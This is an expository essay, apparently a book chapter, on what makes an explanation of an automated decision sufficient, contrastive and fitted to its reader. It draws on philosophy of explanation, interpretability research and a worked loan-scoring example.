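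### Reasons that are enough

A different standard requires a guarantee, as Hempel and Oppenheim did. A set of entries is a sufficient reason for a decision if fixing those entries keeps the decision the same whatever values the others take. The set is minimal if dropping any entry would lose the guarantee. This standard is stricter than the sufficiency score of DeYoung and colleagues, for which the tester only sets the other entries to 0 or deletes them.

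| Entries fixed at the applicant's values | Possible scores | What they guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Income band, missed payment, debt, job | −1 | Refusal |
| Income band, debt, job | −1 to 0 | No approval |
| Missed payment, debt, job | −3 to 0 | No approval |
| Debt, job | −3 to 1 | Nothing |
| Income band, missed payment | −1 or 1 | Nothing |

Refusal requires all four entries, so no smaller set is a sufficient reason for it. If the question is instead why the lender did not approve the loan, there are two minimal sufficient reasons. Both include the debt and the new job, but one adds the income band and the other adds the missed payment. There can therefore be more than one minimal reason, even though each contains nothing superfluous.

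The lender could mislead the applicant by sending just one of them. Suppose it truthfully tells her, "Your income, your high debt and the short time in your job were enough to rule out approval." She gets a pay rise that puts her in band 3 and applies again, expecting approval. But the missed payment is still on her file, so she scores 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, and the lender refers her to an officer instead of approving her. She knew what was enough to prevent approval, but not what would be enough to obtain it. The latter depends on the particular alternative, or foil, that she has in mind.

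### Completeness inside a network

Both standards so far concern the entries on the form. Researchers who study mechanisms also want to know whether they have found all the parts of a network that do a job, a set they call a circuit. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published an influential set of tests for circuits in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". The circuit they found had 26 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

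Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and F a measure of how strongly the model favours the right name over the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The researchers disabled a component by replacing its output with an average value. They set three requirements:

- **Faithfulness:** F(M) and F(C) are close, so the circuit alone does about as well as the whole model.
- **Completeness:** F(M without K) and F(C without K) are close for every set K of components in the circuit.
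- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some K such that removing v as well as K makes a large difference to F(C).

"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the study of explanations, since it concerns only how well the circuit performs. The completeness test is still needed because a circuit can do as well as the model and yet leave out something relevant, as the loan network shows. Suppose an engineer adds a backup unit, which makes the two-point deduction for high debt and a new job only if the original combination unit does not produce a 1. Another engineer, who does not know about the backup, proposes the original three units as the circuit. Removing a unit means setting its result to 0, and F is the applicant's score.

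| Removed | Score from the whole network | Score from the proposed circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 |
| Missed-payment unit | 0 | 0 |
| Income unit | −3 | −3 |
| Combination unit | −1 | 1 |

With nothing removed, the circuit matches the network exactly. When the engineer removes the combination unit, the circuit predicts approval, but the network still refuses the loan because the backup takes over. Anyone who relied on the circuit and deleted that unit to repair the rule would therefore fail. The minimality test also allows for backups. Removing only the backup changes nothing, but removing it along with the combination unit changes the decision, so the backup belongs in the circuit.

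When Wang and colleagues disabled some attention heads, others took over. They reported that their tests supported their circuit overall but exposed gaps in it.

A circuit that passes the tests on one input may not match the network on others. In the original three-unit network, the missed-payment unit alone gives the applicant a score of −1, the same as the full network, because her income adds 2 points and the combination subtracts 2. That one-unit circuit passes all three tests on her application. But averaged over all 32 combinations of inputs, the full network gives 0.5 and the single unit −0.5. Anyone who claims an explanation is complete must therefore state the range of inputs it covers as well as the standard used.

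### Reasons that a solver can check

Some AI systems make it possible to prove that an explanation is complete. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) describes one that schedules photographs by Earth-observation satellites. It uses a solver, a program that searches for the best plan that satisfies explicit constraints, such as each satellite's storage space. An operator may ask why the schedule leaves out a requested photograph.

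The system answers by adding a constraint that forces the photograph into the schedule. If no plan is then possible, it removes the constraints one at a time, running the solver again after each removal, and puts a constraint back only if removing it makes a plan possible. The remaining constraints together rule out the photograph, and each is needed to do so, which makes them the scheduler's counterpart to a minimal sufficient reason.

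Khan requires the result to be sound, complete and minimal. It is sound if each constraint it cites is in the model and is needed, complete if the cited constraints are enough to rule out the photograph, and minimal if no smaller selection of them would be enough. A language model may put the result into ordinary sentences, but it must not add claims.

Khan tested the system on a case with three satellites, ten requests and a single ground station in Svalbard. Seven of the photographs were impossible to schedule. The explanations cited 15 constraints, all of which passed the checks, and corrections based on them made all seven photographs possible. For comparison, Khan wrote a program that looked for reasons in the finished schedule without using the solver. It cited an unnecessary reason for two of the seven photographs, and it missed one reason for each of the three photographs that had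 two.

In those three cases, two satellites could not reach the ground station, and the third had only 1.6 gigabytes free for a 1.8-gigabyte photograph. The comparison program listed only the missing ground contact. Khan warns that incomplete reasons can lead to corrections that have no effect, but by his own account, removing either obstacle would have been enough here. An operator who arranged another ground contact would have got the photograph, but might never have learned that freeing 0.2 gigabytes would also have worked.

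Khan works for Serana AI, the company behind the system. He tested the correctness of its explanations on only one case, which he designed to include such combinations. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often simpler methods fail in practice. The small test matters less for the system's own explanations, because the procedure guarantees that they are sound and complete with respect to the constraints.

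That guarantee depends on two things that a large neural network lacks. People wrote the scheduler's constraints and labelled each one with a term such as "storage" or "downlink", so a proof about them translates easily into words, but a network's weights have no such labels. The solver must also rule out every alternative, which is slow even for schedules: the time for one explanation rose from about 0.2 seconds with 25 requests to 11.3 seconds with 200. Solvers can prove similar claims about small networks, but not about large language models. A researcher can estimate from a sample of inputs how often the cited reasons are enough, but the sample can miss the case that matters to the person asking.

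### When an omission misleads

A person who reads a refusal letter draws conclusions from what it leaves out. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be helpful, so speakers can convey more than they literally say. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more. Grice imagined a teacher who writes a reference for a student seeking a philosophy post and mentions only his good English and regular attendance. Readers conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because the teacher must know his ability and would have mentioned it if it were good.

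The applicant reasons in the same way when she reads, "We refused you because of your high debt." She assumes that the lender knows its own reasons and has given the ones that mattered, so she concludes that her short time in her job did not matter. This is false, since she could get the loan with the same debts once she had been in the job longer. The lender could prevent this mistake by writing, "Your high debt was one of the reasons." That would be more honest, but it would not tell her what the other reasons were.

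Grice's maxim suggests that an omission is a fault when supplying the missing factor would change what the listener predicts or does. By this rule, the letter about debt leaves out too much, but the lender did not need to mention the electricity supply.

It also explains why the same sentence can be adequate for one person and not for another. The sentence "High debt together with a short time in your job weighed most against you" leaves out the missed payment. If the applicant plans to pay off her debts, hearing about it changes nothing, because she will get the loan anyway. But if the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, she could have it removed and get a referral at once. The lender can't know which applies, and mentioning the payment takes only a few words.

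Factors in the applicant's favour can matter just as much. Suppose the lender tells her that it would have approved her with low debt, so she sells a flat she rents out and pays off her debt. Losing the rent moves her down to income band 1, so she scores 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 and gets a referral. If the lender's letter had also mentioned how much her income had helped her, she might not have sold the flat.

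As it stands, the rule covers too much. If the lender added that several of her neighbours had defaulted, she might decide to move house, even though the formula ignores where she lives. So the missing information must concern what contributed to the decision, or correct a mistaken belief about it, and it must make her predictions more accurate. Under the rule, every reply shorter than the full formula would also be incomplete, because the formula would let her predict the result for all 32 combinations. The rule must therefore be limited to predictions she is likely to rely on, such as what will happen if she pays off her debts or disputes an entry.

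Even with those limits, the rule still excludes an omission that the technical standards allow. Suppose a lender uses the same formula but takes off one more point because of the applicant's postcode. Her score is −2. Without that deduction it would be −1, and the lender would still refuse her. Her income band, missed payment, debt and new job form a minimal sufficient reason for the refusal, and the lender could cite them without mentioning the postcode. But she might complain to a regulator if she knew about the postcode, so leaving it out is a fault even though it did not change the decision.

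The connection between factors can be as important as the factors themselves. "Your high debt and the short time in your job each took away a point" names both factors and matches the Shapley values, but an applicant who believed it would wrongly expect only a referral if she cleared her debts. The rule should count the missing connection as an omission.

A lender could apply the rule by sending one group of applicants the short letter and another group the same letter with the extra factor. It would then ask both groups what they plan to do and what result they expect. If the second group predicts the results better, or disputes an entry that the first group does not, the factor belongs in the letter.

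The experiment works only for known factors. The lender can find them in its formula, but a researcher studying a language model first has to find out what influenced the answer. This is easiest when she planted the influence herself, for example by adding a hint to a question. Researchers disagree about what it means when the model's written reasoning then doesn't mention the hint.

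## Contrast: why this rather than that

A lender refuses two people with identical applications, and both ask why. One had expected to get the loan, while the other had only hoped that the lender would refer her file to an officer. An answer that satisfies one may not help the other, because each is comparing the refusal with a different outcome, or foil. A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between the refusal and the foil.

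### Topic and contrast-class

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so nobody can judge it without knowing exactly which question it answers. He identifies a why-question with three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the fact that the questioner asks about. X is the contrast-class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as a reason, such as an earlier event or a purpose. A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". For example, Adam ate the apple rather than a pear because Eve offered him an apple, but an explanation of why he ate it rather than refusing it has to mention his motives.

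The philosopher Alan Garfinkel made a similar point in 1981 with a story in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks. Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. This explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs at all. An explanation can therefore be true without answering the question that was asked.

On van Fraassen's account, a why-question also presupposes that its topic is true, that the other members of the contrast-class are false, and that there is some true reason of the relevant sort. When one of these presuppositions is false, the questioner needs a correction instead of a reason. If a customer asks why the lender refused her rather than referring her, but she misread a letter telling her of a referral, the lender should tell her that she was referred.

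But a reply can answer the right question and still be false. "We would have approved you at another address" addresses the contrast a disappointed borrower has in mind, but it is false because the formula does not use the postcode. *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of van Fraassen's 1980 book, makes a similar point about scientific theories, that wanting a certain sort of question answered is no reason to think a theory that answers it is true.

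### The difference condition

Lipton's *Making a Difference* models contrastive explanation on the controlled experiment. Under his difference condition, as he stated it in 1990, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening.

He tests the idea on paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Suppose Smith has paresis. Most people with untreated syphilis never get it, so a doctor could not have predicted Smith's paresis from his syphilis, as Hempel and Oppenheim's standard would require. But if Jones does not have paresis and never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has the disease. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis would not explain the contrast, although it would still be a cause of Smith's paresis.

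The case also counts against the idea that we explain a contrast by explaining P and then showing that P ruled out Q, since Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it too. Lewis had proposed a better method, which is to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. He said he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. His wish to see friends does not explain the choice, since he had friends in both places. Lipton replies that Lewis's test is too easy to pass. If Oxford had also invited him, Monash's invitation would still not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so it would pass the test without explaining the choice. The difference condition rules out that explanation because Oxford's invitation would correspond to Monash's.

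Suppose the refused applicant's brother has the same income band, a missed payment and high debt, but has had the same employer for ten years. He scores 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 and gets a loan. If she asks why the lender refused her but approved him, the answer is her short time in her job. Her debt also lowered her score, but it cannot explain this contrast because his debt is also high. If she compares herself with a friend who also has a new job and differs from her only in having low debt, the answer is her debt.

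*Explanation's Many Contrasts* distinguishes the contrast between two cases from the contrast between what happened in a single case and what could have happened in it. Lipton thinks that people who ask about the first are often really interested in the second, and that Jones stands in for Smith as he would have been without paresis. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself, which is impossible, but a computer program can be compared with itself by changing one entry in its input.

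Rerunning the application also helps with a difficulty that Lipton leaves open. His condition works smoothly when there are two actual cases to compare, but not when there is only one, as when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. The applicant's question about her own refusal also involves only one actual case, and the second run supplies another.

Lipton also leaves open what to cite when there are several differences. For example, the lender might approve another friend who is in the applicant's income band and has a missed payment, but who has low debt and has been in his job a long time. This friend would still have got the loan if either his debt had been high or his job had been new, but not if both had been true. The lender should therefore cite the combination, although Lipton's difference condition, as stated, does not require this.

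### One refusal and two foils

Changing one entry at a time on the refused applicant's form gives a different answer for each foil:

| Question | Single changes that produce the foil | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Why refusal rather than referral? | No missed payment, or income band 3 | 0 |
| Why refusal rather than approval? | Low debt, or a long time in the job | 1 |

The missed payment helps explain why the lender did not refer her to an officer. It is a poor explanation of why she did not get the loan, because even with no missed payment she would not have got it. High debt together with a short time in the job explains why she did not get the loan. Removing either factor would take her score straight past 0, so neither change would lead to a referral.

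A list of Shapley values doesn't show this, because it gives her missed payment and her high debt the same value of −1, even though only one of them is keeping her from getting the loan.

A foil also makes the question more definite. Of the 32 possible combinations of entries, 24 do not lead to refusal, so it is unclear how her application would have differed if the lender had not refused it. According to Lipton, a foil narrows down the alternative and holds fixed whatever the two cases share. Naming referral as the foil leaves 8 combinations, and keeping her other entries as they are narrows these to the two in the table.

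The foil adds something to a why-question, though some philosophers doubt it. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (Temple, 1988) argues that the contrastive and plain readings of a why-question can and should be equivalent. One way to make them equivalent is to read "Why P rather than Q?" as "Why P and not Q?" But the lender can give only one decision on each application, so "refusal and not referral" and "refusal and not approval" are both true in exactly the same cases as "refusal". If the contrastive questions asked only why these statements are true, they would have the same answer, but their answers in the table differ.

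A defender of the plain reading can correctly reply that the formula, the cut-offs and her four relevant entries answer both questions at once. So when a complete explanation exists, the foil only selects from it. The selection is still valuable. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke, and a complete derivation of the smoke from laws and prior conditions. Many of those conditions would also help the car run normally, so the owner would not know which to change. The applicant's complete list likewise includes her income, which counted in her favour.

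In 2021 the computer scientist Tim Miller gave contrastive explanation a formal definition, using structural causal models. These are sets of equations, like the lender's formula, that show how each variable depends on others. His explanations are pairs that set the actual values of some variables beside alternative values. In the version that *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) generalises, the actual values must partly explain the actual outcome, the alternative values must do the same for the foil, and each variable must differ between the two. For refusal rather than referral, one such pair is:

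⟨missed payment = 1, missed payment = 0⟩

Miller proved that this version, which builds on ordinary explanations, is equivalent to his original definition. The 2023 paper describes this result as both a strength and a weakness, because it makes contrastive explanation simpler but gives non-contrastive explanation a higher status. The result supports Temple to the extent that a contrast does not require a new kind of causal fact, but the foil still determines which facts go into the pair.

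### The nearest application that would have succeeded

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining automated decisions by describing a different input that would have led to another outcome. Nobody has to understand the system's internal workings to do this. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, define such a counterfactual explanation as an altered input x′ that would produce a chosen alternative output y′. Researchers usually look for the closest one:

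x′ = the input that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, f is the system and d measures the distance between two inputs. "If your debt had been low, we would have approved you" is a counterfactual explanation of the refusal.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) warn in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that people often confuse counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones. If a doctor asks why a system recommended one treatment rather than another, a contrastive explanation compares the two treatments, while a counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different patient for whom the system would have recommended the other treatment. The distinction is less clear when a system has only two possible outputs.

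The applicant has more than one route to approval. Low debt would be enough, as would a long time in her job, or income band 3 together with no missed payment. None of these routes contains an unnecessary step. Which is nearest depends on how the lender measures distance. Gower's distance, which Mayne and colleagues use, divides the change in each entry by the range of that entry and averages the results. If the postcode is left out, low debt and a long time in the job tie at a distance of 1/4.

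For a referral, the formula does identify a single nearest change, but not a helpful one. Moving up one income band is a change of one-third of the range, which gives a distance of 1/12, while removing the missed payment gives 1/4. A lender that reported only the nearest change would tell her about her income and leave out the missed payment, even if the missed payment was the only entry she could dispute. Another measure of distance could reverse the order even if the lender made decisions in the same way, so a lender that reports a "smallest change" should also report how it measured size.

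The change that would alter the output may also be one the person cannot make. The applicant can only wait for her time in the job to grow, and a missed payment that really is hers will stay on her file. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man of 60 with a systolic blood pressure of 135. Its explanation might be that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. He can try to lower his blood pressure, but he could not act on a counterfactual about his age. Even the advice about blood pressure is safe only if blood pressure affects his heart as well as the prediction.

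An explanation should include factors that people can't change, even though advice can reasonably leave them out. If a lender deducted points for age, no applicant could act on it, but a regulator would want to know about it more than about anything else in the formula.

### Asking a model for its own smallest change

So far, the counterfactuals about the loan have come from someone rerunning the lender's formula. If a language model made the decision, the applicant could instead ask the model what would have changed its answer. Mayne and colleagues tested how well seven models could answer such questions.

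The researchers used problems small enough to run each model on every combination of inputs, between 1,600 and 1,936 per problem, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. In one problem, a model received a person's age and education and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the others, it predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers then asked the model to alter an input so that it would have given the opposite answer, and checked the result by submitting the altered input in a new conversation.

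When the instructions did not mention how large the change should be, the models usually changed far too much. The alterations by OpenAI's o3 always reversed its answer. But when o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house the problem allowed in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. The refused applicant's equivalent would be, "With the top income band, no missed payment, low debt and a long time in your job, we would have approved you." This is true, but she would learn almost nothing from it about which of these things mattered.

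When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income problem, the share of changes that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36%, averaged over the seven models. No model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any problem. Changes that are too small are more harmful than oversized ones because they make the explanation false, like telling the applicant that she would have got the loan without her missed payment when she would still have been refused.

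Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures. Difficulty in measuring distance cannot fully explain them, because o3 correctly picked the nearest of four alternatives in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. Unstable answers also explain little. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed alterations still failed under every wording. They also read 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model and found no attempt to predict its own answers. The reasoning often referred to some outside model that the DeepSeek model could not check. Instructions to make such predictions raised the share of successful alterations only from 21% to 23%.

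The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the systems of late 2026, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. For small problems, anyone who can rerun the model can search for the smallest change directly, as the researchers did to mark the answers. The search is much harder when the input is free text, because there are endless ways to alter it.

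### Foils for a system with countless outputs

The lender has only three possible decisions, so it could answer the question for both foils in one letter. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷ ten-token replies. Someone who asks why it recommended a medicine may be asking why it didn't recommend another medicine, a lower dose, or a visit to a doctor, and she will seldom say which.

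Early methods for language models required the user to supply the foil. In 2021, Alon Jacovi and colleagues isolated the part of a model's internal representation that distinguished between two possible decisions. In 2022, Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig compared pairs of possible next words. They measured how much each input word raised the score of the model's chosen word relative to the foil's score, rather than how much it raised the chosen word's score alone. Suppose a model writes "refuse" where it might have written "refer". The word "application" in the input may raise both scores by a similar amount and so have little effect on the comparison, while "missed" may raise only the score of "refuse".

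Another option is to let the model name the alternative it rejected. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons models give for these rejections. Each question came with four or six candidate answers and a short profile of each. The model chose a candidate, then named the one it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's stated reason for ruling out a 1921 film was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death to the profile and asked again, the model chose that film. It kept its original choice when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or added either sentence to the profile of a film it had not mentioned. The date was false, but this did not matter for the test because the model's stated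 reason was only that the information was missing.

The overall results are less clear than the example. In a run with three small models and 387 questions, there were 25 cases in which only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate, and 7 in which only the irrelevant sentence did. The odds ratio is 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26. In nearly 350 other cases, the two sentences had the same effect. With a second set of three models, the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the original models chose from six candidates, the counts were 32 and 15, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

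The strongest effect in the study was unrelated to the stated reason. With six candidates, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than when it went to a candidate the model had not mentioned. The rejected candidate is usually the model's second choice, so almost any change to that profile may be enough to change the decision. The relevant and irrelevant sentences also differed in fluency. In the third of cases where they were most alike in fluency, the odds ratio in the first run fell to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant.

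Rastogi's study is a single-author preprint, and Rastogi acknowledges that it does not establish whether the stated reasons caused the original choices. A model that keeps its choice after the repair may still have given a true reason, since a candidate can have more than one defect, just as the applicant would still not get the loan if the lender removed her missed payment. More worryingly, in about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the information that the model had described as missing.

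Some methods explain a model's decision by contrasting it with the alternative the model nearly chose. Buçinca and colleagues criticise these methods because the person may never have considered that alternative. They built a system that recommends physical exercises and predicts what an average person would have chosen instead. It then explains only how the two choices differ, in sentences written by a language model.

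An experiment with 628 participants compared these explanations, which used a predicted foil, with four other conditions: no AI help, ordinary explanations of the recommendation alone, and contrastive explanations whose foil was either random or the participant's own first choice. People who received the predicted foil became better at making such decisions on their own than people who received ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the system's help were no less accurate. Using the participant's own choice made no significant difference to learning or accuracy, but people felt less competent and less independent when they had to choose first.

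The experiment measured how much people learned about choosing exercises, not how well they understood the system, so it is evidence that contrastive explanations are useful but doesn't show whether they are faithful. It also covered only short-term learning. People learned more with the predicted foil than with the random one, but the difference was only marginally significant, so it is uncertain how much guessing the foil correctly matters. Buçinca and colleagues used a prediction of the average person's choice as the foil for everybody, and they suggest that a foil fitted to each individual might work better.

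## Fit to the person who asks

Two people can ask why a lender refused the same application rather than approving it, and still need different answers. The applicant may want to apply again, while an auditor wants to know whether the lender's rule is lawful and an engineer may have to remove it. An answer fits the person who asks if she can understand it and it helps her do what she wants, given what she already knows.

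### Explaining something to someone

A theory of explanation is pragmatic if it makes an explanation's success depend partly on the people involved. Van Fraassen's theory does this through the relevance relation, the part of a why-question that determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. In his best-known illustration, the owner of a tower chose its height so that its shadow would cover a certain terrace at sunset. Someone who asks about physics will hear that the shadow is long because the tower is tall, while someone who asks about the owner's purposes can hear that the tower is tall because of where its shadow had to fall.

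"Why did you refuse me?" is ambiguous in a similar way. The applicant may want to know which entries on the form led to the refusal, or why the lender takes off two points for high debt and a new job. The reason for the deduction might be a manager's worry about redundancies.

In a 1983 book, Peter Achinstein started from the act of explaining, in which a speaker intends her words to make something understandable to an audience by letting them know that her answer is correct. He therefore distinguished a correct explanation from a good one. A clerk could give an applicant a correct explanation that doesn't help her by handing her the printed weights, or a clear but wrong one by blaming her postcode. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) applies Achinstein's distinction to AI and argues for a pragmatic theory, because the demand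 for explainable systems comes largely from what users can legitimately expect. It also recognises a danger in this and considers how such a theory could be reasonably non-subjective.

The psychologist Denis Hilton pointed out in 1990 that the verb "explain" involves someone explaining something to someone. A person can find the causes of an event alone, but explaining the event means choosing the causes that resolve the listener's puzzle. Hilton argued that this choice follows the rules Grice had described for conversation.

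Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested this in 1993. Their participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. The report described both his character and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained to another person why George had done it. Participants tended to talk about the circumstances if they believed that this person already knew about George's character, and about his character if they believed that the person did not. They had all read the same report, so they differed only in what they thought was worth saying.

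Tim Miller brought this research into AI in 2019 with a review of more than 250 papers from philosophy and the social sciences. He complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He concluded that people want contrastive explanations, select a few causes from many, and usually find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that explaining is a social exchange. The last point implies that the lender should find out what the applicant already believes, or at least let her ask a follow-up question.

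### Theories made for AI

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that the purpose of explaining a model is to make it understandable to its stakeholders, the people with an interest in it. Researchers therefore need to decide what understanding a model involves before they choose how to explain it. Páez concludes that the best way to understand a machine-learning model as a whole is through a simpler model that approximates it. Since an approximation is never exactly true of the original, he proposes relaxing the factivity condition, the requirement that an explanation be true. He thinks the condition is impossible to meet for many machine-learning models.

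Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson, who wrote about medical AI in 2022, define explainability as a relation between an explainer and an audience. A decision is explainable to the extent that the explainer can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for their purposes. The same model can therefore be explainable to an engineer but not to a patient. This definition is easier to test than one that refers only to understanding, because an inference is right or wrong. If the applicant infers from the lender's letter that paying off her debts would get her the loan, someone can resubmit the form without the debts and see whether she is right.

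Neither theory determines in advance what each audience will need. To determine this, the philosopher Carlos Zednik used the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for understanding a system that processes information. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) summarises them as computational theory (the problem and the goal), representation and algorithm (the method), and hardware implementation (the physical form). Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices because addition suits the way people pay for goods, does so by a procedure on decimal digits, and carries out that procedure with gears or circuits.

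Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) uses the levels to sort the questions that different stakeholders ask. The top level covers what a system does and why, the middle level covers how it works, and the bottom level covers where in the system something happens. Broadly, people affected by a decision ask top-level questions, while developers need the lower two levels. The lender's formula belongs to the top level. The lender with the formula and the lender with the table of 32 results are the same at that level but differ at the middle one.

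A person's role is only a rough guide to what she will ask, though. An applicant who repairs software for a living may want to know about the network, and an auditor who suspects the lender of hiding a rule may have to look at every level. The levels are more useful for identifying what somebody has asked than for predicting it from her job.

### Whether anything can explain anything

If the questioner's interests decide what counts as relevant, she can apparently choose an absurd relevance relation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this objection to van Fraassen in 1987. They imagined someone who asks why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and who takes astral influence as the relevance relation. On van Fraassen's account, a true description of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth then answers the question. They also showed that for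 any two true statements, one can construct a relevance relation under which the first statement is part of an explanation of the second.

A common reply is that the listener determines which truths the explainer selects and how she words them, but not what is true. This rules out the clerk's explanation that blames the applicant's postcode, because the formula does not use the postcode, whatever the applicant's interests. It does not answer Kitcher and Salmon's objection, because statements about the positions of the planets can also be true. "Mars was rising when you were born" might be true of the applicant, and she might find it satisfying.

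The reply must therefore limit what counts as relevant as well as require truth, and Woodward's test provides a way to do this. If the lender changes the applicant's recorded birth date and reruns the application, her score stays at −1, so the planets cannot be among the reasons. Several kinds of relevance pass the test. Changing her debt would have changed the decision, and so would changing the manager's mind about the two-point deduction before the lender adopted it. She may ask about her debt if she wants to reapply, or about the manager's reasoning if she wants to complain about the policy, but her interest in a factor cannot make it a reason if it made no difference to the decision.

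People can understand the same word in an explanation differently. A lender may count debt as high if it exceeds 40% of a year's income, while an applicant takes "high" to mean more than she can repay. She would then conclude that the lender doubts her ability to repay, although its formula doesn't assess that. The lender can avoid this misunderstanding by stating the 40% limit.

Páez's proposal is a more serious challenge, because he would allow explanations that are not strictly true. In the loan example, suppose the lender gives people the simpler formula that takes off one point each for high debt and a short time in the job. It produces the right decision for 24 of the 32 combinations of entries, including the applicant's. Someone who wants a general idea of how the lender assesses risk would learn a good deal from it, but it would mislead the applicant about the effect of clearing her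 debts.

An approximation can be honest if the lender presents it as one, for example by saying truthfully, "This rule of thumb matches our decision in three out of four combinations." But the applicant then can't rely on the rule for her own case, which is the one she cares about. Relaxing the truth condition is reasonable for a general picture of a model that nobody can describe exactly, but it is a poor basis for telling a particular person why the system refused her or what to do next.

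### One refusal, three readers

The lender could write to the applicant: "We refused your loan because you have high debt and have been in your job only a short time. With your present income, we would have approved you if you had less debt or had been in your job longer. The missed payment on your file also counted against you. Without it, an officer would have reviewed your application, so please tell us if that record is wrong. Your postcode did not affect the decision."

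Every sentence in the letter is true of the formula, but the letter omits the points and the cut-offs. It also does not mention that a rise to income band 3 would have led to a referral, and she has no way to check what it says.

An auditor needs the rule that applies to everyone: "The score is the income band, minus one for a missed payment, minus two for high debt together with a short time in the job. The lender refuses at −1 or below, refers at 0 and approves at 1 or more. Of the 32 combinations of entries, 8 lead to refusal, 8 to referral and 16 to approval. Changing the postcode never changes the decision." This explanation doesn't include the number of real people with each combination. If most people with new jobs are young, the two-point deduction will fall mainly on young people, and the auditor could discover that only from the lender's records.

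The engineer could receive a much shorter note: "On this application the combination unit gives 1, and the output unit multiplies it by −2. Setting the combination unit to 0 raises the score from −1 to 1." The note leaves out the missed payment, the postcode and the meaning of the score, and it is useless to anyone who does not know which entries feed the combination unit.

These accounts have few words in common, but none contradicts another. An auditor can check explanations by looking for contradictions between them. If the lender told the applicant that debt had mattered and told the engineer that debt had no effect on any score, at least one statement would be false, however well each suited its reader.

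Tailoring also lets the explainer choose convenient reasons. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier legal research warning that providers can exploit the ambiguity of explanations written after a decision to select ones that are hard to contest. A lender wanting to avoid disputes could send a letter that mentions the applicant's debt, which she knows about, but omits the missed payment, which she might challenge. The letter would be shorter and easier to read, but it would help the lender more than the applicant.

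### How far to trust a satisfied reader

Experiments give several reasons to be careful about relying on readers to say whether an explanation satisfied them, although asking them is the easiest way to find out whether it fits.

People overrate their understanding of how things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported twelve studies of this in 2002. In the first, 16 graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. Their ratings fell after they wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked. The effect was much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or film plots, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain it.

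Michael Chromik and colleagues found something similar with AI in 2021. They used a method based on Shapley values to show people without technical training how much each input had contributed to a system's predictions. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants became less confident that they understood the system when the researchers tested their understanding. So an applicant who says she understands her refusal letter might be less sure if the lender asked her what would happen if she changed jobs.

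A reason can also work without containing any information. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had an experimenter approach 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier and ask to go first. She gave no reason, a real one (that she was in a rush) or an empty one (that she had to make copies). The share who let her go first depended on how much she wanted to copy:

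| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

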